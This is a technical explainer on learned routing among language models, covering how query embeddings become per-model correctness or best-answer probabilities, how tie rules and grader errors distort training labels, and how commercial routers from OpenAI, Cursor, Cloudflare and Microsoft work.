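# Learned routing among language models: from a query's embedding to the probability that each model answers best

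## What a learned router does

A language model router is a program that chooses which of several language models will answer each user query. Developers now have dozens of models to choose from, which differ in price, speed and what they do well. A company that uses one model for everything either pays a high price for answers to easy questions or gets poor answers to hard ones. A learned router uses records of how each model did on earlier queries to estimate how well each is likely to do on the current one, and chooses based on those estimates.

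*Doing More with Less*, a 2026 survey of the field by Varangot-Reille, Bouvard and colleagues, defines a router as a function that returns the model with the highest score on a query, among those whose cost for that query stays within a budget. The router chooses once for each query, before any model has started to answer, so it has to estimate the scores.

### From text to a choice

The query is x, and the models in the candidate pool are numbered from m = 1 to M. The outcome Y_m is 1 if model m answers x acceptably and 0 if it does not, though what should count as acceptable, or as best, is open to argument. The router's main task is to estimate each model's correctness probability p_m(x), the chance that Y_m = 1 given the query. Calling model m costs c_m. The router's output, r(x), is the number of the model that gets the query.

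The text first passes through an encoder, a neural network that turns it into an embedding φ(x). This is a fixed-length list of numbers, in practice hundreds or thousands of them. Encoders learn to give similar embeddings to texts with similar meanings, so two questions about integrals end up near each other even if they share few words. Old records are therefore useful for a new query, because they probably include similar queries even though they almost never include the same one.

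A second component, the predictor, turns the embedding into one score per model. In the simplest design, each model has its own vector of weights, w_m, and its score is the dot product of w_m and φ(x), which is the sum of the products of their matching entries. For a toy embedding with two entries, φ(x) = (1, 0.5), a model with weights (2, −1) gets a score of 2 × 1 + (−1) × 0.5 = 1.5.

Such a score can be any number, positive or negative, and two standard functions convert it into a probability. The sigmoid, 1/(1 + e^(−s)), maps each model's score s separately to a value between 0 and 1. A score of 0 becomes 0.5, and large positive scores approach 1. The softmax converts all the models' scores together by raising e to the power of each score and dividing each result by their total, so the probabilities sum to 1.

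| Model | Weights w_m | Score | Sigmoid | Softmax |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | (2, −1) | 1.5 | 0.82 | 0.69 |
| B | (1, −1) | 0.5 | 0.62 | 0.25 |
| C | (−2, 2) | −1.0 | 0.27 | 0.06 |

The sigmoid column suits correctness probabilities. Its entries add up to 1.71, which is possible because A and B may well both answer correctly. The softmax column suits best-model probabilities, the chance that each model's answer is the best in the pool. These add up to 1, so a higher probability for one model leaves less for the others. In practice, an engineer trains the weights for one purpose or the other. The table applies both functions to the same scores only to show the arithmetic.

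What remains is the choice. If all calls cost the same, the router takes the model with the highest probability, and since both functions preserve the order of the scores, A wins in either column. Prices complicate this. Varangot-Reille and colleagues also give a version of their definition that subtracts cost from quality, which in the present notation reads

r(x) = the m that maximises p_m(x) − λ·c_m,

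where λ (lambda) sets how much quality the operator will give up to save a unit of money. Suppose a call to A costs 10 cents, calls to B and C cost 1 cent each, and λ is 0.03 per cent spent. Model A then comes to 0.82 − 0.30 = 0.52 and B to 0.62 − 0.03 = 0.59, so the query goes to B. Had the router put the softmax figures into the same formula, A would have won by 0.39 to 0.22. B is quite likely to give an acceptable answer and quite unlikely to give the best one, and a router that confuses the two probabilities will overpay.

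Published routers vary this scheme in many ways but keep its basic outline. *Dynamic Model Routing and Cascading for Efficient LLM Inference* (Moslem and Kelleher, 2026) describes RouterDC, a 2024 system that trains an encoder together with one vector per language model and sends each query to the model whose vector is most similar to the query's. The decision takes one pass through the encoder, and no language model runs until the router has chosen one.

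### Why routing can pay

Consider a pool of three models and a workload of four queries.

| | Model A | Model B | Model C | Oracle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Query 1 | right | right | wrong | right |
| Query 2 | right | right | wrong | right |
| Query 3 | right | wrong | wrong | right |
| Query 4 | wrong | wrong | right | right |
| Share right | 75% | 50% | 25% | 100% |

Model A is the best single model, with a score of 75%. The oracle, a hypothetical router that chooses after every model's result is known, scores 100%. A router can therefore improve on A by at most 25 points on this workload. All of that gain comes from C, the worst model on average, because C succeeds on exactly the queries where A fails.

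B adds nothing to accuracy, since A is right wherever B is, but it can save money. At the prices above, sending every query to A costs 40 cents. A router that sent query 3 to A and the rest to B would cost 13 cents and still get 75% right. Sending query 4 to C instead would raise accuracy to 100% at the same cost.

A real router has to predict which model will answer best, and wrong predictions quickly reduce the gain. If it correctly sends query 4 to C but also sends query 3 there because it treats the two as similar, it gains one right answer and loses another. It then scores 75%, the same as using A for every query. Choosing models at random would score 50% on average, but a useful router has to beat A's 75%.

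Models in real pools do have complementary strengths. *How Cursor Router chooses the right model for the task*, by O'Keefe and Volkov, reports that when the company behind the coding tool Cursor compared models on its users' work, none led in every category. Grok gave good value on routine jobs such as Git commands, Sol did well at planning and understanding a codebase, Opus was strong on database queries and performance work, and Fable stood out at debugging.

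### Cascades and mixtures of experts

A cascade calls a cheap model first, checks the answer, and moves on to a stronger model only if the answer seems inadequate. An actual answer provides more information than the question alone, but getting it can mean extra calls and a longer wait. On the four queries above, a cascade that tried B, then A, then C, with a flawless checker between them, would get everything right for 25 cents, against 13 for the oracle; query 4 alone would take three calls. Varangot-Reille and colleagues describe a hybrid that, after checking one answer, may pass the query to any model in the pool instead of following a fixed sequence. It generally beats both plain cascades and plain routers, though it still needs several generations for some queries.

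The word "router" also has an older use inside single models. Many large language models are mixtures of experts, in which some layers contain several parallel subnetworks, the experts, and a small gating layer picks a few of them for each piece of text. The gate is usually one linear layer followed by a softmax, which is close to the toy predictor above. But as Varangot-Reille and colleagues explain, the gate and experts are trained together, so every expert must be a neural network and the set of experts is fixed once training ends. A router between language models is separate from them, so it can take account of price, delay or whether a provider's service is up, and its operator can add or drop a model at any time. However, the models never adapt to the router, and the router starts with no record of how well a new model performs.

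### Ancestry

The problem is much older than language models. In 1976 the computer scientist John Rice described the algorithm selection problem. Several algorithms can often solve the same kind of task and none is fastest on every instance, so Rice proposed measuring features of the instance and finding a mapping from those features to the algorithm likely to perform best. The pipeline above does this with embeddings as the features and language models as the algorithms. Robert Jacobs, Michael Jordan, Steven Nowlan and Geoffrey Hinton introduced a neural version in 1991, training several small networks jointly with a gating network that learned which of them to rely on for each input. Routers for language models followed in 2023. Tal Shnitzer and colleagues used existing benchmark results to predict whether each model would answer a new query correctly. Moslem and Kelleher note that, in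 practice, Shnitzer's team estimated this from the model's results on the most similar past queries. Later that year Keming Lu and colleagues trained a router to predict the scores that a reward model, a network trained to rate answers, would give each candidate model's answer.

### Routers in products

Routing reached a mass audience in August 2025, when OpenAI launched GPT-5 in ChatGPT. According to OpenAI's *GPT-5 system card*, GPT-5 combined a fast model, a slower reasoning model and a router that chose between them. The router chose based on the type of conversation, its complexity, the need for tools and any explicit request in the prompt, such as "think hard about this". OpenAI trained it continuously on live signals, including when users switched models, which responses they preferred, and measured correctness. OpenAI did not say how the router weighed these factors or whether price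 affected the choice.

The Decoder reported that some users found OpenAI's routing opaque and unreliable, and that some suspected the company of using it to push costly requests towards cheaper models. Users couldn't check this from the outside, because a poor answer looks the same whether the router has misjudged the question or the operator has set λ high. OpenAI responded by letting users choose between Auto, Fast and Thinking settings.

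OpenAI then cut back automatic routing in ChatGPT in stages. According to Gizmodo's *OpenAI Defaults Free Users to Cheapest Model to Cut Back on Costs*, on 11 December 2025 it removed automatic switching to the reasoning model for free users and for subscribers to Go, a cheaper plan, and made GPT-5.2 Instant their default. In March 2026 the company moved the function for other paying users into a configuration menu, under the name "Auto-switch to Thinking", as the release note in Devicebase's *Updates to the model picker in ChatGPT* (2026) shows. When GPT-5.5 was current, OpenAI told users that ChatGPT might still switch from Instant to Thinking on more complex tasks. OpenAI had also announced in the system card that it planned to merge the fast and reasoning abilities into a single model "in the near future". More than a year later, OpenAI's *GPT-6 and other models in ChatGPT* still lists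 Instant and Thinking separately for GPT-6.2.

Routers have multiplied in tools for programmers and businesses, where customers pay for each call and benefit directly from the savings. The Pragmatic Engineer's *The Pulse*, a 2026 survey of the trend, lists half a dozen vendors, including Not Diamond, whose router works inside the model marketplace OpenRouter.

Cursor's router, launched in July 2026, is a classifier that runs before any model does. The company trained it on more than 600,000 live requests, with user satisfaction as the target. O'Keefe and Volkov later described the mechanism, in which a predictor called Compass gives each turn of a conversation a score between 0 and 1 for how likely the user is to be satisfied. The training signal comes from what the user does next. Moving on to another task counts in favour of the response, and correcting the agent counts against it. The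 signal was positive for 96% of the turns Compass rated most likely to succeed and 71% of those it rated least likely.

The system compares that score with a threshold to decide whether the turn stays with a cheap model. If the turn does not stay, the system labels it by domain, task and a few other traits, and looks up which frontier model has done best on turns with that label. A frontier model qualifies only if the records give about 75% confidence that it beats the cheap model on those turns. An optimiser then picks the mix of qualifying models with the largest expected gain for a given average cost per turn.

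Compass therefore produces one number per query, while the pipeline above produces M. A single difficulty score cannot show that two equally hard queries need different models. Cursor's task labels compensate for this with averages over broad categories. O'Keefe and Volkov write that they want the router to predict each model's expected quality and cost, which would mean estimating p_m(x) and c_m directly.

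In September 2026, Cloudflare announced a router for AI Gateway, its service that passes customers' requests to model providers. Cloudflare's *Cut your AI spend with AI Gateway's Auto Router* (2026) describes a router that classifies each request by complexity and chooses a model by balancing expected quality against the cost of tokens, the word fragments by which providers bill. According to InfoQ's *Cloudflare Adds Auto Router to AI Gateway, Picking a Model per Request* (2026), the classifier also scores ambiguity, stakes and dependence on context. p_m(x) does not account for stakes, because it measures how likely a wrong answer is but not how much harm it would do. Practitioners have asked whether a judgement of stakes remains valid throughout a long agent session.

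Microsoft's router is the closest commercial match to the pipeline. According to Microsoft's *Model router in Foundry Models*, from November 2026, it first discards the models that cannot serve a request, for instance because they do not accept images. It then estimates how well each remaining model would answer, and picks one according to whether the customer has asked for quality, low cost or a balance. The pool holds more than 40 models. The query x includes the developer's standing instructions, the descriptions of available tools and the whole conversation so far, including the user's last message.

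Treating each query as a separate call also works less well in long conversations. Providers cache the text a model has already processed, which makes the next call to the same model cheaper, and a router that switches models loses that saving. Cursor includes the cost of such cache misses in its training data and in the savings it reports. A Microsoft preview feature keeps a conversation on its current model while the cache is probably still usable and the model's estimated quality is comparable to that of the alternatives. In both products, the cost c_m of a call depends on which model answered last.

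## What counts as the best response

To learn from past queries, a router needs a judgment of how well each model answered them. An engineer can record whether each model's answer was acceptable and train the router to estimate each model's probability of being correct. Alternatively, the engineer can record only which model answered best and train the router to estimate each model's probability of giving the best answer. The choice matters because these two probabilities can be highest for different models.

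### Being right and being best

For example, three models with the same price might answer a large group of similar queries. A and B are right and C is wrong on 60% of the queries, and only C is right on the other 40%. If tied models share the credit for a win equally, A and B each have a 60% probability of being right and a 30% probability of answering best. For C, both probabilities are 40%.

| | A | B | C |
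|---|---|---|---|
| 60% of queries | right | right | wrong |
| 40% of queries | wrong | wrong | right |
| Correctness probability | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.4 |
| Best-model probability | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.4 |

Suppose the embeddings of these queries are so similar that the router has to send them all to one model. If it chooses by correctness probability, it picks A or B and gets 60% of the queries right. If it chooses by best-model probability, it picks C and gets 40% right, because A and B succeed on the same queries and split the credit, while C gets full credit for each query it answers correctly.

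Wydmuch, Kuznetsov and colleagues (2018), in *A no-regret generalization of hierarchical softmax to extreme multi-label classification*, analysed the same problem in software that attaches tags to texts. When a training text had several correct tags, popular tools picked one of them at random and ignored the others. Over many examples this amounts to sharing the credit. In routing terms, it replaces p_m(x) with

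q_m(x) = the expected value of Y_m / (Y_1 + … + Y_M),

where a query that no model gets right contributes zero. In their counterexample three tags are correct with probabilities 0.6, 0.5 and 0.4. The random pick turns these into 0.35, 0.25 and 0.40, so the classifier chooses the least likely tag of the three.

Wydmuch and colleagues also proved that sharing credit preserves the ranking of models by accuracy when their outcomes are independent given the input. Two models get equal credit when both are right and none when both are wrong, so their credit differs only when exactly one of them succeeds. Under independence, the more accurate of the two succeeds alone more often.

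The router's only input is the query's embedding. Queries with nearly the same embedding still differ in ways that make some models succeed together and others fail together, as in the table, so their results are not independent and the guarantee no longer holds. Independence would be a fair assumption if the router could identify each exact query, since each model generates its answer separately.

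Shared credit also obscures how accurate the models are. If ten models are each right on 90% of queries, independently of one another, each has a best-model probability of 0.100, and this falls only to 0.097 if each is right on 30%. *When More Experts Hurt* (2026) describes a related difficulty in learning to defer, where a classifier either answers a case or passes it to one of several experts. As accurate experts join the pool, the shared distribution flattens and the system learns less well.

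When responses have graded scores, a label that records only the best model also discards how much better its response was. Suppose model A always scores 0.80, while model B scores 0.81 on 60% of queries and 0.20 on the rest. B is the best model on most queries, but its average score is 0.57, compared with A's 0.80. The probability that a model answers best is the right target only when a second-best response has no value.

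It is therefore safer to store one entry per model than only the winner, because an engineer would need the full row of entries to work out the winner under a different rule later. *RACER* (2026) takes this approach and defines the correct target for a query as the set of all models that answer it correctly, which may be empty.

### Tie rules and hidden prices

Ties are common enough that the tie-breaking rule affects many of the labels. *LLM Router* (2026) reports how often all the models tied in three candidate pools. Every model was right on 24% of queries in a pool of frontier models, 6% in a pool of small models and 53% in a mixed pool. Every model was wrong on another 14%, 8% and 13%, respectively. So between 14% and 65% of queries had no single best model, and some of the remaining queries must also have had ties for first place.

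If model A is right with probability 0.9 and a cheaper model B is independently right with probability 0.8, the share of queries on which each is labeled best depends heavily on the rule for ties.

| Who gets the label in a tie | A | B | Neither is right |
|---|---|---|---|
| The cheaper model | 18% | 80% | 2% |
| Both, half each | 54% | 44% | 2% |
| The model that is more accurate overall | 90% | 8% | 2% |

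Suppose model A answers 90% of queries correctly and model B, which is cheaper, answers 80% correctly, with independent errors. If ties go to the cheaper model, A is labeled best only when it is right and B is wrong, which happens with probability 0.9 × 0.2 = 0.18. A router trained on these labels will strongly favor B, even though A is more accurate.

Such a rule builds a price preference into the labels but leaves its strength unspecified. B would get more labels than A once its accuracy passed about 47%, whether it cost half as much or a hundredth of a cent less. Under the formula from the previous section, p_m(x) − λ·c_m, the query goes to B only if λ times the saving exceeds the ten points of lost accuracy. Training on cheapest-winner labels and then subtracting λ·c_m counts the price twice.

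Labels of this kind are standard where the aim is to save money. *HyDRA* (2026), for example, defines its oracle as the cheapest model that resolves each query. In *IPR* (2025), the operator states how much quality to give up relative to the best available model, and the system picks the cheapest model within that tolerance. *IPR* grades quality on a continuous scale, where exact ties are rare, so the tolerance in effect also determines what counts as a tie.

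### What the probability ranges over

Language models usually choose their words partly at random, so the same model can answer the same query correctly once and wrongly the next time. A correctness probability of 0.6 can mean that a model has a 60% chance on every query in a group, or that it always succeeds on 60% of them and always fails on the others, but the router has no way to distinguish them. A predictor estimates the average of p_m(x) over all queries with nearly the same embedding, which mixes the two cases.

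If a model has the same 60% chance of giving the best answer to every query, a better embedding cannot improve the router, though sampling several answers per query gives more reliable labels. If the chance varies between queries, a better embedding might help the router tell them apart, but repeated sampling does not.

Lai, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *From Sampled Outcomes to Capability Distributions*, measured the randomness in models' scores on single queries. They took 200 training queries from each of three benchmarks: GPQA (graduate-level science), MATH-500 (mathematics) and DROP (reading comprehension). They had GPT-4o reword each query five ways without changing its meaning, then had six models answer every version five times. This gave 25 scores for each model on each query, whereas most routing datasets have one.

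The winning model changed between samples on 97% of GPQA queries, 66.5% of DROP queries and 64.5% of MATH-500 queries. These rates probably overstate how often any one label is wrong, because 25 scores per model give a second winner many chances to appear. On DROP, labels based on one answer disagreed with labels based on all the answers 47% of the time, which is a more direct measure. Most of the variation on GPQA and MATH-500 came from sampling, but on DROP rewording the question mattered slightly more than sampling.

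Lai and colleagues then trained seven kinds of router on labels from the repeated answers. Each label is based on a model's average quality, minus penalties for its average cost and for how much its quality varied. Routers trained on these labels beat those trained on single-answer labels in 40 of 42 comparisons, usually by one to three points on a scale that combines quality and cost. For the router they examined most closely, averaging alone raised the mean result from 0.612 to 0.626, and adding the penalty for variability raised it to 0.648.

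That second gain is harder to interpret than the first. When answers are either right or wrong, an average accuracy of p gives a standard deviation of √(p(1 − p)), so the standard deviation adds no new information. Lai and colleagues' default penalty, 0.2 times the standard deviation, lowers accuracies of 0.9 and 0.8 to 0.84 and 0.72. This widens the gap from 10 points to 12, which has much the same effect as giving price slightly less weight.

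Sampling 25 answers costs 25 times as much as sampling one. Three rewordings with three answers each worked nearly as well. A scheme that began with four answers and added more only for doubtful queries needed 7.75 answers on average. The same randomness inflates the score of any oracle that picks winners from single answers, because the oracle also gets credit for lucky answers.

### Where the scores come from

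All of this assumes that someone can tell whether an answer is right. In practice a program usually decides, and programs make mistakes. Gupta and Joshi (2026), in *Checking the Checkers*, survey 58 studies of such errors, mostly from the training of language models. They describe a grader by two rates: ρ⁺, the chance that it accepts a wrong answer, and ρ⁻, the chance that it rejects a right one. A model with true correctness probability p then appears to have

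ρ⁺ + (1 − ρ⁺ − ρ⁻)·p.

If the grader's rates of rejecting right answers and accepting wrong ones are the same for every model and add up to less than 1, the models stay in the right order but the gaps between them shrink. With a grader that rejects 40% of right answers and accepts no wrong ones, accuracies of 0.9 for an expensive model and 0.8 for a cheap one become 0.54 and 0.48. The expensive model now seems only six points better instead of ten, so the router will choose the cheap one too often.

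Grading errors that affect models unequally can reverse their ranking. Suppose model A is right 80% of the time but writes a quarter of its right answers in a form the grader cannot read. It scores 60% and ranks below a model that is right 70% of the time and always writes answers the grader can read.

Exact match, which compares a model's final answer with a stored reference, takes the least work of any method. Each comparison takes almost none, but someone has to write the references, and the method only suits questions with short, definite answers. Its errors are mainly right answers marked wrong. Gupta and Joshi collect figures showing that when rule-based checkers accept a mathematics answer, they are correct at least 99% of the time. The checkers accept 86–93% of right answers in mathematics on average, but only 35–58% in general science.

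*TinyV* (2025) traces most of these rejections to differences in language, formatting and notation. Answers to free-form questions are harder to grade. In *When Answer Evaluation Misleads Confidence Selection* (2026), exact match rejected 48 of 115 right answers and accepted none of 26 wrong ones. A looser rule, which accepted any answer containing the reference, rejected only 19 right answers but accepted two wrong ones.

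Unit tests run a model's program on chosen inputs and check what it does. They take skilled work to write and machine time to run on every answer. They sometimes accept wrong programs, because no finite set of inputs covers everything a program might do. The rate depends on the task. *Precise Debugging Benchmark* (2026) found 4 faulty programs among 216 that had passed their tests, or 1.85%, and cites a rate of 6.5% for a sample from another benchmark.

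The rates are higher for repairs to real software. *Patch correctness in automated program repair* (2026) describes an audit of 877 accepted repairs on SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of issues from real projects, in which 68 failed when the auditors ran all of the developers' tests. *SWE-Proof* (2026) overturned 26.8% of accepted repairs on the same benchmark by writing new tests that the reference repair passed and the model's repair failed. Some of those repairs may have been acceptable, since a program can differ from the reference without being wrong. The auditors in the first study checked 77 suspicious repairs by hand and judged 22 incorrect and 4 correct, but could not decide on the other 51.

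Reward models need no reference answer, and each score takes one pass through a network that can be fairly small. The best model tested in *RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) has 8 billion parameters. It picked the one right answer out of four on 78% of mathematics questions and 66% of questions with precise instructions, such as avoiding a certain letter, compared with 25% for random guessing.

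Reward scores have two drawbacks as labels. Reward models are normally trained only on the difference between the scores of two answers to the same query, so the scale has no natural zero and the engineer has to decide what score counts as acceptable. Reward models can also score one correct answer above another for no good reason. Malik and colleagues tested this with questions such as "Name a color of the rainbow" and found some arbitrary preferences even in the leading reward models. If each query is labeled with the language model whose answer scored highest, the router will learn those preferences as if they were differences in skill.

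The most flexible grader is a language model acting as judge. *Reliability without Validity* (Norman, Rivera and Hughes, 2026) tested 21 judges priced between $0.15 and $5 per million input tokens in April 2026. At those prices, grading ten models' answers to 10,000 queries, at about 1,000 input tokens per answer, would cost between $15 and $500, often less than generating the answers.

Judges do well when they can check an answer against a reference. On questions with whole-number answers in *KCSAT-ML* (2026), a judge that saw the right answer agreed with fixed rules on 99.3% of the responses that the rules could parse. Longer answers are harder to judge. In *Beyond Case Law* (2026), a judge agreed with human raters on 88.3% of answers to legal questions. Nearly all its errors were rejections, often of correct answers that lacked detail. Gupta and Joshi report the opposite tendency in mathematics,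 where one judge accepted 33.6% of wrong answers and rejected 16.2% of right ones.

Norman and colleagues had judges choose between two answers rather than score one, but their results show how much the choice of judge matters. On questions with an objectively correct answer, the judges' agreement with the key ranged from 64.5% to 96.4%. Llama 3.3 70B ranked fifth of 21 on a benchmark of human preferences but twentieth on the one for correctness. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (2026) found that adding votes from the same judge barely improved accuracy. Gupta and Joshi report that nine different frontier judges make such similar mistakes that they provide only about as much information as two independent votes. People can also compare answers directly, but their preferences give no absolute score.

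### When scoring errors become labels

In *Unsolvability Ceiling in Multi-LLM Routing* (May 2026), Garg and Sagtani examined what happens when a router learns from a judge's scores. They used 51,689 queries from six benchmarks, which include conversations, general instructions, programming tasks and two sets of multiple-choice questions, MMLU on many academic subjects and MedQA on medicine. Four models from Google's Gemma 4 family answered every query, always choosing the most probable next token, which removes most of the randomness of sampling.

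A Gemma model with the same weights as one of the four then scored each answer 0, 1 or 2. Each query was labeled with the cheapest model that scored 2. No model scored 2 on 17% of queries, and Garg and Sagtani tried to find out how many of those queries none of the four could actually answer. For the multiple-choice questions, they could compare the judge's scores with exact match on the chosen letter. The table gives the percentage of answers that each method counted as right.

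| Gemma 4 model | MMLU, judge | MMLU, exact match | MedQA, judge | MedQA, exact match |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2B | 42.4 | 53.2 | 38.1 | 42.9 |
| 4B | 47.3 | 62.1 | 50.8 | 59.0 |
| 26B | 54.5 | 77.0 | 84.4 | 78.4 |
| 31B | 58.3 | 82.1 | 88.8 | 83.3 |

The judge's errors varied by model and by subject. On MMLU it scored every model lower than exact match did, and it underrated the strongest model most. The largest model's advantage over the smallest was 29 points by exact match but only 16 by the judge. On MedQA the judge overrated the two larger models, which increased the advantage from 40 points to 51. Garg and Sagtani attribute this to the judge giving full marks to fluent medical prose even when the model chose the wrong letter.

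Cut-off answers explain part of the difference. The researchers limited MMLU answers to 256 tokens and MedQA answers to 512, and 65% and 57% of them, respectively, hit the limit. The judge usually gave an unfinished answer a score of 0 or 1, even if the model had already found the right letter. The study does not separate this effect from the judge's stylistic preferences.

Exact match was also flawed because it excluded answers with no readable answer letter, which made up 12.4% of the smallest model's MMLU answers and 5.4% of the largest's. Counting them as wrong would lower the two models' scores to about 47% and 78%, still above the judge's figures.

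The evidence on unsolvable queries is weaker. Garg and Sagtani report that about 18% of MMLU queries and 17% of MedQA queries are unsolvable under exact-match scoring, but these figures are the largest model's error rates. Smaller models must correctly answer some of the queries it misses, so the true shares are probably lower. Whether a query is unsolvable also depends on which models are in the pool. When the researchers gave DeepSeek-V3 a sample of queries that all four Gemma models had failed, it solved 47% of the MMLU queries and 36% of the MedQA queries.

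Garg and Sagtani also trained three routers on 12,000 general instructions from the Alpaca dataset. The smallest model was the label for 79.3% of these instructions, compared with 50.3% across all six benchmarks. Two routers used surface features such as length and punctuation, and the third was DistilBERT, a small language model that reads the text. All three sent nearly every instruction to the smallest model and scored between 79.3% and 79.4%, about the same as always choosing that model. Replacing the features with random numbers gave the same score, as did shuffling the labels.

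Weighting the rare labels more heavily ended the pattern, but the resulting router picked the right model only 41.6% of the time. Averaged over the four models, it correctly routed 31% of the queries that belonged to each, compared with 25% for guessing. The features therefore held little information about which model was needed, and the uneven labels were only part of the problem.

The tie rule, which always gives the label to the cheapest successful model, also contributed. The largest model beat the smallest on these instructions by 72.5% to 66.4% on the judge's scores, but it received only 4.2% of the labels because of this rule. Sending everything to the smallest model might be sensible if six points of quality are worth less than the extra cost, but a router trained on these labels cannot make that comparison. On MedQA, where the largest model was more than twice as accurate as the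 smallest, the same router did about as well as the smallest model alone.

Garg and Sagtani estimate that faulty labels and the collapse together account for a loss of 13 to 17 points on the knowledge benchmarks. However, they trained their routers only on Alpaca, which has no answer key, and never trained one on corrected labels. The study shows that a judge can distort the measured differences between models, but not how much a router would gain from better grading.

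### Soft labels from groups of similar queries

*Breaking the Tie* (Lu, Ji and colleagues, October 2026) proposes a different way to handle ties. When several models answer a query correctly, some may be strong in the subject and others merely lucky, so choosing a winner arbitrarily can train the router to prefer a lucky model. The method uses the models' results on similar queries to distinguish strong models from lucky ones.

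It first embeds all the training queries and clusters them by similarity. For each cluster, it counts how many queries each model answers correctly. Every query then gets a soft label, a set of target probabilities instead of a single winner. Models that failed on the query get zero. The others divide the probability through a softmax of their cluster counts, so a model with a good record on similar queries gets more. Finally, BERT, a small text encoder, learns to predict these targets.

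Lu and colleagues tested the method with five open models on seven benchmarks in mathematics, programming and reasoning.

| Method | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| Oracle | 90.00% |
| Soft labels | 79.79% |
| Best model for each benchmark | 78.82% |
| Linear router | 78.13% |
| Best single model | 77.23% |
| One winner per query, by cluster record | 71.30% |

The most informative comparison is between soft labels and single-winner labels built from the same cluster records. Soft labels did 8.5 points better. Single-winner labels, which assigned each query to the cluster's best successful model, produced a router worse than the best single model, so the benefit came from dividing the credit among models, not just from choosing a better winner.

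The advantage over other approaches is small. Soft labels beat the best single model by 2.6 points and a linear router by 1.7. They beat choosing the best model for each benchmark by one point, although that requires knowing which benchmark a query comes from. The scores on HumanEval, one of the programming benchmarks, imply a test set of only 33 problems, so one problem changes the overall average by 0.4 points. For a stronger pool of models, whose best member scored 80.93%, Lu and colleagues report 83.99% in their text but 85.02% in their table.

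The published formula also leaves unclear whether the experiments used raw counts. It puts raw counts into the softmax, so a model with five more right answers than its only rival in a cluster would get over 99% of the probability, which is almost a single-winner label. If the counts were shares between 0 and 1, a lead of five percentage points would give 51%. The large gap between the two kinds of label in the experiments suggests a smaller scale than the formula implies.

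Soft labels do not remove the conflict between being right and being best, because the targets for each query still add up to 1. If the A, B and C queries from the start of this section form one cluster, A and B have equal records, so each gets half the credit on the 60% of queries they both answer correctly. C gets all the credit on the other 40%. The average targets are again 0.3, 0.3 and 0.4, and the router picks C.

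A weak model that is occasionally the only one to answer correctly can therefore attract more queries than it should. This may help explain why the router's accuracy fell from 66.5% to 63.3% when Lu and colleagues added Mixtral-8x7B, which averages 45%, to a pool of three better models. A router that accurately estimated each model's probability of answering correctly would not have done worse, since it could have left Mixtral unused.

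## Turning a query into a vector

A router's predictor receives only the query's embedding φ(x), not its text, so neither better labels nor a better predictor can recover a distinction that the encoder has lost.

### From tokens to one vector

The encoder first splits the text into tokens and looks up a starting vector for each one. At this point a token has the same vector wherever it occurs. A stack of layers then uses a mechanism called attention to update every vector with information from other tokens. After the last layer, the vector for "Python" in a question about snakes differs from the one in a question about software. The encoder produces one of these contextual vectors for each token, so longer queries have more of them.

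The predictor needs a vector of fixed length, which pooling produces. Mean pooling averages the tokens' contextual vectors, so (1, 0), (0, 1) and (2, 2) become (1, 1). Some encoders instead add a special marker at the start of the text and keep only its final vector, which depends on all the other tokens. In models built to generate text, each token's vector depends only on that token and the ones before it, so engineers keep the last token's vector, the only one that reflects the whole query.

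The table describes four of the encoders that Lu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Routing Without Embeddings*, compared.

| Encoder | Main training task | Pooling | Entries in the vector | Longest input (tokens) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MiniLM-L6 | match texts by meaning | mean | 384 | 512 |
| BGE-base | match texts by meaning | start marker | 768 | 512 |
| ModernBERT-base | fill in hidden tokens | start marker | 768 | 8,192 |
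| Qwen2.5-0.5B | predict the next token | last token | 896 | 32,768 |

The largest Qwen2.5 model, with 72 billion parameters, produces a vector with 8,192 entries. The limit on input length can matter as much as the number of entries. In English, 512 tokens are roughly 2,000 characters, and one in a hundred of the test queries in this comparison were longer than 6,600 characters. If a user pastes a long document and puts the question at the end, an encoder that cuts off the excess may produce an embedding that doesn't reflect the question.

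The vector's entries have no assigned meanings. *Right, Wrong, or Unfinished* (2026) points out that a single entry need not correspond to difficulty or to any particular kind of reasoning. The predictor has to find combinations of entries that correlate with success or failure.

### What similarity training keeps and loses

Sentence encoders such as MiniLM and BGE learn from pairs of texts. Training raises the cosine similarity of texts that belong together, such as a question and its paraphrase, and lowers it for unrelated texts. (Cosine similarity is the cosine of the angle between two vectors, and runs from −1 to 1.) The vectors preserve topic and general meaning across changes of wording, which makes them useful for search. But training does little to preserve details that don't affect which texts match, and a query's difficulty often depends on such details.

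For example, the questions "What is the remainder when 7^2 is divided by 1,000?" and "What is the remainder when 7^222 is divided by 1,000?" differ by two characters, so a sentence encoder is likely to place them very close together. The answer to both is 49, but the first takes one multiplication, while the second requires noticing that the last three digits of the powers of 7 repeat every 20 steps. *SeLMRoute* (Perifanis, Pavlidis and Symeonidis, 2026) gives a similar example from programming. A question about Python dictionary syntax and a request to find a timing bug across several interacting functions are both about Python, but they need very different abilities.

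Suppose one region of the vector space contains equal numbers of easy and hard queries. A cheap model answers 95% of the easy queries and 20% of the hard ones correctly, and an expensive model answers 98% and 90%. If the difference in price, multiplied by λ, is 0.20, subtracting it from the expensive model's accuracy gives 0.78 on easy queries and 0.70 on hard ones. The easy queries should therefore go to the cheap model and the hard ones to the expensive model. A router that cannot distinguish them can use only the models' average accuracies, 0.575 and 0.94, so it sends every query to the expensive model and overpays on half of them. If the price term doubles to 0.40, it sends every query to the cheap model and gets 80% of the hard ones wrong.

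There is some evidence that routers use sentence embeddings mostly to identify a query's subject. Perifanis and colleagues tested different representations on 11,481 queries from LLMRouterBench, a collection of recorded model answers, with a pool of 20 small models. A router using embeddings from GTE-Qwen2, a large sentence encoder, averaged 71.16% accuracy. Replacing the embedding with a label for one of five broad domains, such as mathematics or code, gave 71.08%. The best single model scored 68.81% and the oracle 91.91%. The domain labels came from the benchmark, so a live router would have to predict them, but the embedding evidently gave this predictor little useful information beyond the domain.

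### Frozen and fine-tuned encoders

An engineer can use an encoder as it is or continue training it on routing records. If the encoder is frozen, the engineer trains only the predictor, and can compute the vectors once, store them and reuse them for any candidate pool. But if the two remainder problems have almost the same vector, the predictor can separate them only if its output changes sharply with tiny differences between vectors, and it would need many similar examples to learn which differences matter.

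Fine-tuning changes the encoder's weights to reduce routing errors, so it can move the embeddings of two problems apart when the models' results on them differ. It needs more labeled data and more compute, and the encoder may memorise peculiarities of the training set. It also fits the embedding to one pool of models, so adding a model may require retraining.

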